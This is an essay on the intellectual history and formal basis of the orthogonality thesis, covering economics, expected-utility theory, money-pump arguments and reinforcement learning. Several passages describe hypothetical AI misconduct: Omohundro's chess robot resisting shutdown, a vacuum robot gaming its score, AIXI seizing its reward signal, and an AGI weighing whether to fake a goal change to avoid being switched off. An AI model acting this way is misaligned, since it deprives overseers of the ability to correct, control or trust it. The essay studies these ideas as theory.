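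Stigler and Becker recommended that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar from person to person. Mises Daily's *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* quotes their article's claim that tastes do not "differ importantly between people" and calls it startling. When two people behave differently, the economist should keep looking for a difference in their incomes or the prices they face. In their view, for example, a man who listens to more music every year has become better at listening rather than acquired a new taste, so an hour of music now gives him more of what he always wanted.

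Stigler and Becker defended the assumption that people have largely the same tastes as a way to get more useful research done. Most economists stopped explaining behavior once they reached tastes, which Stigler and Becker thought was too early. They did not base the assumption on studies of minds, and it may not be true of people. A 2014 field experiment that borrowed their title, *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, found considerable differences between people in preferences such as willingness to take risks.

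All the same, the article is awkward for anyone who traces the orthogonality thesis to "economics". A theory can take goals as given, in the sense that it does not explain them, without assuming that they vary. Someone trained by Stigler and Becker would be used to the idea that agents want much the same things underneath, and might find the convergent-ends view more natural than a colleague trained on Robbins would. (People who share tastes need not have good ones, of course, and human tastes say little about those of a machine.)

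### Simon on instrumental reason

Herbert Simon connects economics with AI more directly than anyone else. He helped write the Logic Theorist, one of the first AI programs, in the 1950s, and won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978. In *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983), he called reason "wholly instrumental", meaning that it can help us reach our goals but cannot determine what they should be. Smus quotes the passage in *Reason in Human Affairs by Herbert Simon*.

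Robbins was mainly dividing work between economics and ethics. Simon's claim is about reason itself, so it is much closer to Bostrom's picture of intelligence as a skill that can serve any goal. Simon also gave an argument for it, which Spender quotes at the head of his chapter (*Simon and Knight*, 2024). Before we can choose an action by reasoning, we must already have facts and "a set of should's". If we try to justify those shoulds by logic, we need further shoulds as premises, and we have to accept those without proof.

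Spender's account, which he calls speculative, suggests that Simon may owe his view of ends to philosophy and municipal government at least as much as to economics. As a student in Chicago in the 1930s, Simon joined the political science department because a degree in economics would have required him to take accounting. He wrote a paper on how the city of Milwaukee divided scarce money between competing aims, and realized that the officials' values determined what the facts meant to them. He also learned from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, a leading logical positivist. The logical positivists thought that factual statements have meaning only if observation can test them, which left statements about values without scientific meaning.

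Simon also did not believe that people are utility maximizers. Expected-utility theory requires an agent to know all its options and assign probabilities to every future event, so he called it the "Olympian model" and thought it suited gods better than humans. He instead proposed "bounded rationality", in which limited minds deal with one or a few problems at a time. So a person can hold that reason only finds means to given ends while rejecting economists' usual model of how it does so.

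Simon's view of his own life does not fit well with the idea that ends are given. In his autobiography, quoted in the profile *Herbert Simon*, he wrote that our goals are often vague and "do not guide the search so much as emerge from it". If that describes intelligent agents in general, searching for a way to reach a goal can change the goal, and intelligence and goals are less separate than his remark about instrumental reason suggests.

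### Cold War rationality

Historians have asked why the utility maximizer became so popular in the decades after the Second World War. *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* (2013), by Paul Erickson and five other historians, describes mathematicians and social scientists who tried to reduce rationality to formal rules that a machine could follow. Many worked at or for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force on nuclear strategy. A calculation seemed safer to them than the judgement of a frightened general. The book contrasts this view of rationality with an older one that included judgement and reflection as well as calculation.

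The political theorist S. M. Amadae puts more weight on politics. *Rationalizing Capitalist Democracy* (2003) presents rational choice theory, the study of social life as the choices of consistent individuals, as an American answer to Marxism. One of her main cases is the economist Kenneth Arrow. When he was at RAND in 1948, a colleague asked how game theory could treat a whole country as a single player with its own preferences. Arrow responded by proving that no voting rule can combine everyone's rankings of the options while meeting a few reasonable conditions. His proof let citizens rank the options in any consistent order, because a theory of democracy should not decide in advance what citizens may want.

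That is a good reason to leave goals open in a theory of voting, but it has nothing to do with whether very intelligent citizens would come to want the same things.

These histories suggest that utility theory might have been a smaller subject without the Cold War. Military money helped, and so did business money. Spender reports that business foundations paid lavishly for the turn towards "scientific rigor" at Chicago. But patrons can explain why an idea spread without explaining where it came from. Wicksteed and Robbins wrote long before RAND existed, and according to Lutz, the narrowing of rationality to the choice of means goes back to Thomas Hobbes and David Hume. The philosopher Max Horkheimer, a critic of the change, also described it as a long one. In a passage quoted in *A Critique of Instrumental Reason in Economics* (Stewart 1995), he wrote that reason once meant grasping the eternal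 ideas that were to serve as people's goals, and that today its work is to find means.

It also matters what the patrons were paying for, because under Vavova's rule economists have a reason to revise their beliefs if factors unrelated to the model's accuracy made it spread. The Cold War history provides some evidence that they did, since much of the model's appeal was that people could calculate with it.

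### The rational agent in AI

The standard AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first appeared in 1995. It defines a rational agent as one that chooses the action it can expect to score highest on a "performance measure", given what it has perceived and already knows. The designer picks the measure, which Russell and Norvig warn is harder than it looks. If a robot vacuum cleaner is scored on how much dirt it picks up, a rational robot can clean the floor, tip the dirt out and clean it up again. This behavior is rational by the robot's measure, and Bostrom would later make a similar point about the paperclip maximizer.

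Later editions list economics among the disciplines that contributed to AI. David Parkes and Michael Wellman made AI's debt to economics the theme of *Economic reasoning and artificial intelligence* (2015). They wrote that AI researchers are trying to build a synthetic *homo economicus*, which they named *machina economicus*. They meant a perfectly rational agent, not a selfish one, so a designer could give it the goal of feeding the hungry.

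Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, used economics to argue that such machines would be dangerous. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that an agent with inconsistent preferences wastes resources, so he expected a system able to improve itself to become something like the rational agent of microeconomics. He relied on John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that an agent with suitably consistent preferences acts as if maximizing expected utility. His example was a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. It would resist being switched off, because it could not play chess while off, and it would try to acquire more resources.

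In *The Superintelligent Will*, the paper that named the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom cites Omohundro. This citation is perhaps the paper's clearest documented link to microeconomics, but it appears in the second half, where it supports instrumental convergence, which concerns means and not final goals. In the part about orthogonality, Bostrom discusses Hume and Parfit instead. Readers of both halves may well absorb some microeconomics along with the thesis, but the citation does not show that Bostrom got the thesis from economists.

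Economics and AI also take goals as given for different reasons. An economist describes people who already have goals, and leaves those goals unexplained to keep the theory simple. A programmer who writes a chess program has to specify what counts as winning, or the program will do nothing useful. She can then tell the same program to try to lose, and it will look just as many moves ahead. She was trained to think of goals as replaceable, but she learned this by working with a system whose goal she could replace. That is some evidence that a system's goal can change without changing its abilities, at least for programs with a separate part that specifies the goal. It is weaker evidence about a system whose goals and abilities developed together.

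### The instrumental definition as a choice

In *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), the AI researchers Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart examined how people define human-level AI. They call one view the "instrumentality thesis", which holds that intelligence is a means to whatever ends an agent has. They find it in Russell's 2019 account of the "standard model", on which machines are intelligent to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve their objectives. They also find it in Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as an ability to achieve goals in many environments, and they connect it with utility theory and Hume.

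Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think the instrumental definition of intelligence is optional. "Intelligence" is partly a word of praise, like "health", so anyone who defines it has to decide which abilities are worth praising. One could include the ability to work out which goals are worth pursuing. People who accept the instrumental definition are also more likely to build machines that pursue their designers' goals without being able to question them. They argue that whether we want such machines or ones that can dissent is a question about values.

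They are right that researchers could define intelligence differently. But their footnote says that Bostrom calls the instrumentality thesis the orthogonality thesis, which confuses a definition with a claim about which agents could exist. Someone could define intelligence as skill in reaching goals and still believe that every highly skilled agent ends up benevolent. A new definition also wouldn't make the paperclip maximizer impossible. If we called a machine intelligent only when it had worthwhile goals, the paperclip maximizer would count as unintelligent but could still outwit us.

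Their stronger point is that if engineers learn the standard model and build machines to fit it, the machines will seem to confirm it. Someone who looked at those machines and concluded that intelligence and good goals are generally unrelated would partly be observing the effects of how the engineers were taught. This affects the tendency version of the thesis much more than the possibility version, because a machine that fits the model is possible regardless of why someone built it.

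Russell has since turned against the standard model. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he argued that designers should stop giving machines fixed objectives and instead build machines that are uncertain about what people want and try to learn it. He changed his mind because he feared that intelligent machines would pursue bad goals very effectively, not because he had decided that they would choose good ones anyway.

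### Evidence against a single route

The mathematician Norbert Wiener came to this fear from outside economics. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he warned that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, we had better be quite sure that the purpose we put into it is "the purpose which we really desire". He drew on old stories about magic, including W. W. Jacobs's *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a couple wish for two hundred pounds and receive exactly that sum as compensation for the death of their son.

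Wiener had a doctorate in philosophy and spent part of the war working on how to aim anti-aircraft guns. He was critical of the economists' rational agent, and in *Cybernetics* (1948) he called von Neumann's completely intelligent and ruthless game player "an abstraction and a perversion of the facts". He still saw that a capable machine could pursue a terrible purpose, which counts against the idea that only someone who had absorbed the economic model would think this.

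Wiener's article is weaker evidence than it might be, because he knew game theory well and discussed game-playing machines in it, so he was not outside the tradition. He was also writing about purposes that people give to machines, and did not claim that a mind of any intelligence could have almost any final goal. Still, the stories he used are hard to read as products of economics, and their tellers readily imagined great power serving a badly chosen wish.

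Economists well versed in economic theory could also resist the idea that goals are simply given. Frank Knight, who led the Chicago economics department when Simon was a student there, thought of goals as something people work out. According to Spender, he thought economists should ask how far markets and other institutions let people discover their own values and develop higher ones.

Documents like these can show how an idea passed from one writer to another. Becker took up Robbins's definition, Russell and Norvig acknowledged economics, and Bostrom cited Omohundro. But because this idea is so old, a resemblance between two texts is weak evidence that one influenced the other. Simon began *From substantive to procedural rationality* by observing that economists and cognitive psychologists both studied rational choice but seldom exchanged ideas.

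Even a complete chain of citations would not show what caused any one person to believe the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom might have believed it before reading Omohundro and cited him because he agreed. A reader of Russell and Norvig might have found the idea of a rational agent natural because she already thought that clever people can want anything.

The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein wrote a paper tracing Simon's view of the mind as a computer to its social origins, and Simon sent them comments on the manuscript. Their paper *Herbert Simon on mind as computer* is based on those comments. Most people whose beliefs historians explain never get to reply, but a reply would not necessarily settle where the beliefs came from. Spender describes Simon's autobiography as "highly crafted", and suspects that Knight, whom it never mentions, influenced Simon more than he realized.

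## Formal analysis: what expected-utility theory implies about goals

Economists avoid specifying people's goals mainly because this suits their work. But expected-utility theory, their standard theory of rational choice, might still provide a reason to think that goals and intelligence vary independently.

According to expected-utility theory, a rational agent chooses as if maximizing the probability-weighted average of a utility function. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) introduces the idea with a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. The bet has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4, or £3. To calculate expected utility instead, we replace the pounds with numbers for how much the agent wants each outcome.

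### The axioms and the theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern started with an agent's preferences between lotteries, meaning lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. They assumed that these preferences satisfy four axioms:

- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
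- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and will keep B when the chance of C is high enough.
- **Independence.** If the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble with some chance of A to an otherwise identical gamble with the same chance of B.

They proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function *u* such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. For a lottery with outcomes x₁ to xₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

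expected utility = p₁ × u(x₁) + p₂ × u(x₂) + … + pₙ × u(xₙ)

Conversely, an agent whose preferences break any of the axioms cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility. But the axioms don't limit what the agent wants, so a saint and a torturer could both satisfy them.

### One calculation, two goals

Suppose a machine can use one lorryload of steel either to strengthen a town's flood wall or to supply a paperclip factory. It assigns a 30 per cent probability to a flood. If the steel goes to the wall, nobody will die. If it goes to the factory, a flood would kill 50 people and wreck the factory before it made any paperclips, but without a flood the factory would make a million.

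| Action | Expected deaths | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the wall | 0 | 0 |
| Supply the factory | 0.3 × 50 = 15 | 0.7 × 1,000,000 = 700,000 |

The machine strengthens the wall if its utility function is the negative of the number of deaths, and supplies the factory if its utility function is the number of paperclips. It uses the same probabilities and the same method of choosing in both cases.

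A better weather forecast would not necessarily make the two machines choose the same action. If both revised the chance of a flood to 90 per cent, supplying the factory would mean 45 expected deaths and 100,000 expected paperclips, and each machine would make the same choice as before.

They might still agree by coincidence. Suppose the factory already holds five million paperclips, which a flood would wash away unless the wall is strengthened. At the original 30 per cent chance of a flood, the paperclip machine expects to end up with five million paperclips if it strengthens the wall and 0.7 × 6 million, or 4.2 million, if it doesn't. It therefore strengthens the wall, which also protects the town, although it values only paperclips.

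### Why the calculation is not evidence

As Heylighen points out, the variables for what an agent knows and the variables for what it values are independent in decision theory from the start. We could change the utility function without changing anything else only because we had assumed this independence. That assumption can make the orthogonality thesis seem obvious after a few exercises like this.

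Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is a mathematical result, so it would still be true if every very intelligent mind came to want the same good things. The most intelligent agents would then have similar utility functions. Learning the theorem should therefore not change how likely we think such convergence is.

The theorem also has nothing to do with intelligence, because the probabilities in the formula can be foolish. A man who is certain that eating cheese prevents floods can maximize expected utility by eating cheese. To derive the orthogonality thesis from the theory, we also have to assume that an agent's forecasts and plans could improve almost without limit while its utility function stayed the same, which is more or less the thesis itself.

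The theorem does rule out the objection that caring only about paperclips is so odd that it must lead to inconsistent choices. But consistent preferences may still be ones that no mind could have. A description can seem coherent and still be impossible to satisfy, like that of a village barber who shaves all the men in the village who don't shave themselves, and no one else.

### Armstrong's concession

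Stuart Armstrong, who wrote one of the main defences of the orthogonality thesis, saw how much the case for it depends on the utility function. In an early draft of *General purpose intelligence*, he wrote that the usual picture of a rational agent fits the thesis perfectly, because it separates the goal from the "intelligence module" that works out what to do. Anyone can then demonstrate the thesis by swapping one utility function for another.

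In the published version of *General purpose intelligence* (2013), Armstrong added a distinction between prescriptive and descriptive utility functions. A prescriptive utility function is one that a programmer writes into the machine and the machine consults. A descriptive one is our summary of preferences the agent has for some other reason. Armstrong said the orthogonality thesis would be "trivially true" for a machine with a prescriptive utility function, but noted that neural networks, evolved programs and human beings are not built like that. From that point on, he argued without assuming that agents have a separate utility function.

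This matters for the counter-debunking argument because it shows that at least one prominent defender did not rest his case on the economists' model. His further arguments start from things like the variety of human motives and, whether or not they are good, do not depend on the utility function.

He still needed some idea of what a goal is, and in a footnote he informally suggested that an agent has a goal if it brings about similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If a machine ends up making ice cream wherever we put it, making ice cream is probably one of its goals. A person could accept this test without knowing any expected-utility theory.

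### Do intelligent agents have to maximize utility?

Some writers on AI would say that Armstrong gave up the utility function too easily. They think any sufficiently advanced agent will end up acting like a utility maximizer, because it would otherwise keep losing things it wants.

The usual illustration is a "money pump". Suppose a man prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. Starting with tea, he swaps it for juice, swaps the juice for coffee, and pays a penny to swap the coffee for tea. He now has the tea he started with and one penny less, and we can repeat the trades. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) uses examples of this kind to defend the axioms as requirements of rationality. The argument about AI is a prediction that a very capable machine will act as if maximizing expected utility, because it would avoid such losses and avoiding them requires obeying the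 axioms.

Yudkowsky begins his Arbital essay, *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, by asking why an AI would care which formalism is popular with academics. So he was aware of the suspicion that expected utility is only a scholarly habit, and he offered the argument from avoidable losses as a reason to use it anyway.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that this argument relies on theorems that do not exist. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that agents who obey the axioms can be represented as maximizers, but not that agents who break them lose anything. Thornley found the same gap in the other theorems people cite. For example, "Dutch book" arguments show how a bookmaker could profit from someone whose probabilities are inconsistent, but they concern beliefs and place no limits on preferences.

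Thornley mainly challenges the completeness axiom. Suppose you have to choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, and you don't prefer either. Someone then adds a dollar to the egg. If you had been indifferent, you would now prefer the egg with the dollar, but you may well still have no preference. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent with such gaps violates completeness.

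The gap allows someone to exploit you, but your preferences don't force you to make the trades that would let them. Suppose you start with the egg and the dollar. You might swap them for the album, since you don't prefer either, and then swap the album for the egg alone for the same reason, losing a dollar overall. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option you have already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, you would then refuse the egg alone. If you know in advance what trades are coming, can reason backwards from them, and have transitive strict preferences, this policy protects you without ever requiring you to act against a preference.

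Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so Thornley thinks they are in trouble too.

In reply to Thornley's essay, one commenter proved a small theorem about money pumps and complained that Thornley was using the word "theorem" oddly. But the commenter agreed that completeness needs its own defence, and that people who worry about AI must give a separate reason to expect it to have goals at all. In *Why not subagents*, John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that an agent that avoids needless losses must be a utility maximizer. Thornley answered that they had considered only one, short-sighted rule for choosing with incomplete preferences. Petersen then set out theorems in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) to show that agents with incomplete preferences need not suffer these losses.

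A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* suspected that Petersen's agent settles on a plan at the start and then behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen replied that repeated choices don't shrink the set of options the agent may choose, except to a limited extent when the agent is unaware of some possibilities.

Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness works if we only want to predict behavior. He thinks the argument fails at continuity instead. An agent might pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent risk of some disaster, and still pay a penny if the risk were 0.1 per cent, or any smaller number. This agent violates the continuity axiom, but each penny buys it a lower risk, so it has not fallen for a money pump.

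Later papers have mostly agreed with the critics. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) concludes that rational agents need not be representable as utility maximizers, and adds that maximizing is not always a sensible use of limited computing power. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that when developers collect data to teach AI systems human values, they generally make people pick one of two answers and don't let them say that the two are incomparable. Such data can't be used to test whether human preferences are complete, because people had no way to report a gap.

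The critics have the stronger argument, at least against anyone who says that mathematics alone makes advanced agents into utility maximizers. But even if they were wrong, that would add very little support for the orthogonality thesis, because a money pump works the same way whether the goods are drinks, paperclips or human lives. An agent that learns to avoid money pumps will become more consistent in pursuing whatever it wants.

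The agent's utility function would also be only a description of how it acts. Bales says the claim worth testing is about how an AI acts, not whether it contains an explicit utility function. A bird might choose its food as if maximizing calories per hour, but we can't find a calorie goal in its brain and replace it with a goal of making paperclips. The case that Armstrong called trivial requires a machine with a goal we can remove, and money-pump arguments don't show that intelligent agents have such a goal.

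The thesis doesn't depend on the critics being wrong, either. An agent that could not choose between more paperclips and more staples would have incomplete preferences, but it might be just as dangerous to people, whose atoms it could use to make either one.

### Every behavior maximizes something

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that expected utility can trivially describe any behavior if we apply it to whole histories of actions. For example, we can assign a utility of 1 to the history in which the man with the tea swaps tea for juice, swaps juice for coffee and pays a penny for the tea, and 0 to every other history. He then maximizes his utility perfectly. In the same way, a stone rolling down a hill maximizes the utility function that assigns 1 to rolling down that hill.

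Armstrong's early draft relies on this fact when it treats every goal as equivalent to maximizing some utility function. But the fact is more of a problem than a help for the orthogonality thesis. If any behavior can count as the perfect pursuit of some goal, then no behavior shows a lack of intelligence. Even a terrible chess player could be perfectly pursuing the goal of losing in exactly that way. We could no longer tell low intelligence from an unusual goal by watching what an agent does, so we could not observe one changing while the other stayed fixed.

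To avoid this, we have to restrict what counts as a goal. We might require goals to concern results in the world, or use Armstrong's test of whether an agent reaches similar outcomes from different starting points. Expected-utility theory can't supply this restriction, or most of the content of the claim that a brilliant agent could have a terrible goal.

The same problem affects predictions. In a summary of Bales's paper, Riley Harris lists the claims we would need to predict an AI's behavior from expected-utility theory. One of them is that we can predict what utility maximizers do, and Bales rejects it along with the others. If we know only that a machine will maximize something, we can't tell whether it is dangerous.

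### Whether utility is computable

Heylighen also argues that no real intelligence could keep its knowledge and its values separate. His main reason is the frame problem, which is that no agent can check every consequence that might be relevant to a decision.

Heylighen illustrates this with chess. If each turn offers about 30 moves and a game lasts about 60 turns, there are 30⁶⁰ possible games, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world is far more complex. A machine that wanted to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider an endless list of threats, such as rust, termites, lightning and nesting birds, and also how its precautions interfere with each other. For example, replacing wood with metal to stop the termites makes the rust worse. He concludes that a realistic utility function is "physically uncomputable".

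Living things cope because their values guide their attention. A thirsty animal looks for water without first cataloguing the whole landscape. Heylighen thinks today's language models cope in a similar way, because they absorbed human values along with human knowledge from their training text. An AI that evaluated every thought against a single fixed goal would lose this guidance and become less intelligent.

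This does not refute the possibility version of the thesis, because the same problem arises for every difficult goal, including kind ones. Heylighen is surely right that nothing could find the best way to make paperclips by checking every possible future. Nothing could find the best way to reduce suffering like that either, so if the frame problem ruled out intelligent paperclip makers, it would also rule out intelligent doctors.

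By estimating which positions are promising, chess programs can beat any human player while examining only a minute fraction of those 4 × 10⁸⁸ games. Heylighen would say that these estimates are themselves values, and in a sense they are, but they serve the goal of winning. A program that played to lose would need different estimates, ones that favor positions where the opponent has to take its queen. So an intelligent agent needs some sense of what is relevant to its goal, but it doesn't follow that the agent has to care about anything good.

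Arbital makes a related point about people. If someone offered us something of overwhelming importance in exchange for paperclips, we could make them sensibly. We would remember to harvest and eat food in the meantime, and we wouldn't find the problem impossibly hard. We would presumably be as flexible as usual. To refute the possibility version, Heylighen would have to show that a mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake could not be equally flexible.

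His argument is stronger against the tendency version. If the practical way to build an intelligent machine is to train it on human writing, and it picks up human values along with the knowledge, then the machines people actually build may not have goals independent of their intelligence. Whether they do depends on facts about those machines, which we can't infer from the number of possible chess games.

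### A machine that rewrites its own goal

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) also arrived at exceptions to the orthogonality thesis while working entirely within the utility framework. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* uses utility functions and game theory throughout. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a human's.)

The argument begins with a machine that wants only paperclips. Its programmers become frightened and think about switching it off. The machine could promise to look after them, but they have no reason to believe it, because once it was powerful enough it would have no reason to keep the promise. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want.

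An example with invented numbers shows why it might be rational for the machine to change its goal. Suppose that if it keeps its original goal, there is a 90 per cent chance that the programmers will switch it off before it has made any paperclips, and a 10 per cent chance that it will survive and make ten million. Its expected output is then one million. If it instead comes to care about the programmers as well as paperclips, they will certainly leave it running, but it will make only five million. That is still more than one million, so by the standard of its original goal, the machine should change its goal.

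Miller and colleagues argue that the machine may do better by really changing its goal than by pretending to, because other agents may be able to observe at least part of its utility function and treat it accordingly. In their most vivid example, a villain with a brain scanner will shoot you unless you really do come to want something else. If the machine could reliably fool everyone, it would prefer to pretend. But after a real change, it would no longer want to turn its programmers into paperclips, even when it had the power to.

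The preprint *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* describes a more extreme case, in which many machines compete for scarce resources and any machine that falls slightly behind its rivals dies. Machines that care more about being good allies, or about taking revenge on anyone who crosses them, get better treatment. Each machine therefore gives a little more weight to influencing the others and a little less to its original goals. Unless they can agree to stop, the survivors might all end up with nearly the same utility function.

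Miller and colleagues distinguish strong and weak forms of the thesis, but define them differently from Arbital. In their strong form, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal in any given environment. In their weak form, there is some environment where each combination can exist. They think their cases contradict only the strong form. A machine with no serious rivals has no reason to change its goal, and could want paperclips forever.

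These cases give little support to the hopeful form of the convergent-ends view, because the machines in the competition converge on whatever helps them survive, which could include ruthless threats. But the paper also challenges the claim that the economists' model leads directly to the orthogonality thesis. In most economic theory, an agent's utility function is fixed. When Miller and colleagues allowed it to change, they found reasons within the same theory for intelligence to influence final goals.

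### What is left without the frame

Some people may believe the orthogonality thesis only because they think that intelligent agents maximize utility and that a utility function can represent any goal. If they give up this framework, they should also give up the thesis, or at least return to their earlier view. It is doubtful that all intelligent agents maximize utility in any useful sense, and the claim that a utility function can represent any goal is an assumption.

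The possibility version, however, doesn't depend on the four axioms. A navigation program can use the same map to find a route to a hospital or a casino. Bostrom's argument that a search for effective plans can serve any goal is a more ambitious version of this observation. It may fail for minds whose knowledge and aims developed together, but it doesn't fail because someone's preferences violate the completeness axiom.

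Expected-utility theory never supported the tendency version. Most of the utility functions we could write down ignore human welfare, but that alone doesn't show that an AI will probably have one of them, because engineers don't choose a machine's goals by drawing a function at random. The theory doesn't cover how engineers do choose those goals or how often they get what they intended.

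## Formal analysis: reward in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning implements the separation of goals from abilities in software. An engineer writes a reward function and gives it to a learning algorithm that would accept almost any other. If she tries enough different reward functions, she will see the same method produce systems that do opposite things, which teaches her more than a theorem about utility functions could.

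### States, actions and rewards

Researchers usually describe the problem facing such a system as a Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- **States** are the situations the system can be in.
- **Actions** are the things it can do in each state.
- **Transitions** are the probabilities of each next state, given the current state and the action. "Markov" means that nothing earlier in the history affects these probabilities.
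- **Reward** is the number the system receives after each action.
- **The discount** is a number γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

If the rewards are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the aim is to find a policy, meaning a rule for choosing an action in every state, that maximizes the expected value of

r₁ + γ × r₂ + γ² × r₃ + …

A hypothetical watering robot works in a greenhouse divided into a three-by-three grid of squares. Seedlings grow in the top left corner, and an uncovered fuse box sits in the bottom right. The robot moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the seedlings and watering them, which ends the task, and 0 for every other move. The discount factor is 0.9.

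A standard algorithm called value iteration gives every square a value, starting from zero. It then repeatedly replaces each value with the best available sum of the reward for a move and 0.9 times the value of the square that the move leads to. On the first pass, the two squares beside the seedlings get a value of 1. On the second, the squares two moves away get 0.9 × 1, or 0.9. After four passes the numbers stop changing:

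| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | seedlings | 1 | 0.9 |
| **Middle** | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| **Bottom** | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

A robot that starts in the middle square moves up or left, towards the higher numbers, and waters the seedlings on its second move.

If the engineer changes only the reward function, so that the robot gets 1 for pouring water on the fuse box and nothing for watering the seedlings, value iteration produces the same table with its rows and columns in reverse order. The robot soaks the fuse box on its second move, as it did the seedlings, so it is exactly as good at this task as it was at gardening. The separation holds by definition, because the reward function is one item on the list and no other item depends on it.

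The trained robot is less flexible than the algorithm, though. If it keeps only the table, the same nine squares hold both its knowledge of the greenhouse and its pursuit of the seedlings, so the engineer can't replace the goal without losing the knowledge and has to train the robot again. A robot that also stored a map could reuse the map. So one learning method can serve opposite goals, but it doesn't follow that every trained system contains a goal that someone could replace.

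### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, went further and defined intelligence itself in terms of reward. They collected definitions from psychologists and other experts and condensed them into one, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for the intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

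The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. Simpler environments get more weight because Legg and Hutter wanted to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

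Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 3-bit program describes a guessing game and a 10-bit program describes chess. An agent that earns half the available reward in the guessing game and nothing at chess scores 0.5 × 1/8, or about 0.06. An agent that wins every game of chess but can do nothing else scores 1/1,024, or about 0.001. This is why Legg and Hutter give a low score to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion. Nobody can calculate the true scores, because no program can compute K in general, but *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) proposes a version that a computer can estimate.

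The formula has no term for the agent's own goal. Legg and Hutter wanted a test that would work on agents that don't understand language, so they borrowed the method people use with animals, which is to reward them with treats. The environment determines what earns a reward. Some critics have not objected to this. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, rejects the appeal to Occam's razor but welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to performance across many environments.

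Taken literally, however, the formula conflicts with the orthogonality thesis. A brilliant machine that cared only about paperclips and ignored reward would score badly, since few environments reward making paperclips. One that skilfully avoided reward would score below a machine acting at random. The highest scores go to agents that pursue reward, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. So a student who learned this definition would learn that intelligence can serve any task, but also to measure it by one fixed goal.

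AIXI, an agent Hutter had already devised, has the highest possible score. Before each action, it considers every computable environment consistent with all it has observed, gives the simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. Nobody could build AIXI, because its calculation cannot be completed. Reward reaches AIXI as a number among its observations, so it would feed orphans or starve them equally well, depending on which produced more reward. It would also take control of the reward signal if it could. Legg and Hutter saw this problem and compared it to a person taking drugs. They conceded that it would be more accurate to have a separate "goal system" that judged the state of the world and issued the reward, but they treated it as part of the environment for convenience.

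### The claim that reinforcement learning caused the fear

People have begun to use reinforcement learning to explain why AI researchers are afraid. Brown (2026) argues in *Screaming in a windowless van* that the people who run the AI companies got their idea of what AI must become from bad science fiction and from how AI worked before language models. He credits the argument to Sam (2026), in *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices*, an issue of the newsletter *Apperceptive*.

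Brown's version is roughly as follows. Google DeepMind's programs mastered video games, chess and Go through reinforcement learning. Researchers who worked on such programs got used to choosing a reward and then finding that the program earned it in some unwelcome way. Sam describes the paperclip maximizer as a system of this kind, whose creator specified the reward badly. Researchers therefore expected powerful AI to pursue a reward relentlessly. Instead, they got language models, which learn mainly by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text. The training scores each prediction by itself, with no distant goal, so the old fear no longer applies. *Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms* similarly attributes very high estimates of the danger to a set of ideas in which other kinds of advanced AI were "barely even conceivable".

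Brown makes some mistakes about the technology. He dates Google's paper on the transformer, the neural-network design behind modern language models, to 2016 instead of 2017. He also concludes that language models contain no representation of the world, although a passage he quotes from Sam allows that they may represent a good deal about how the world is structured. His claim about where people's beliefs came from could still be right, but neither he nor Sam supports it with evidence about what particular researchers studied and when they changed their minds.

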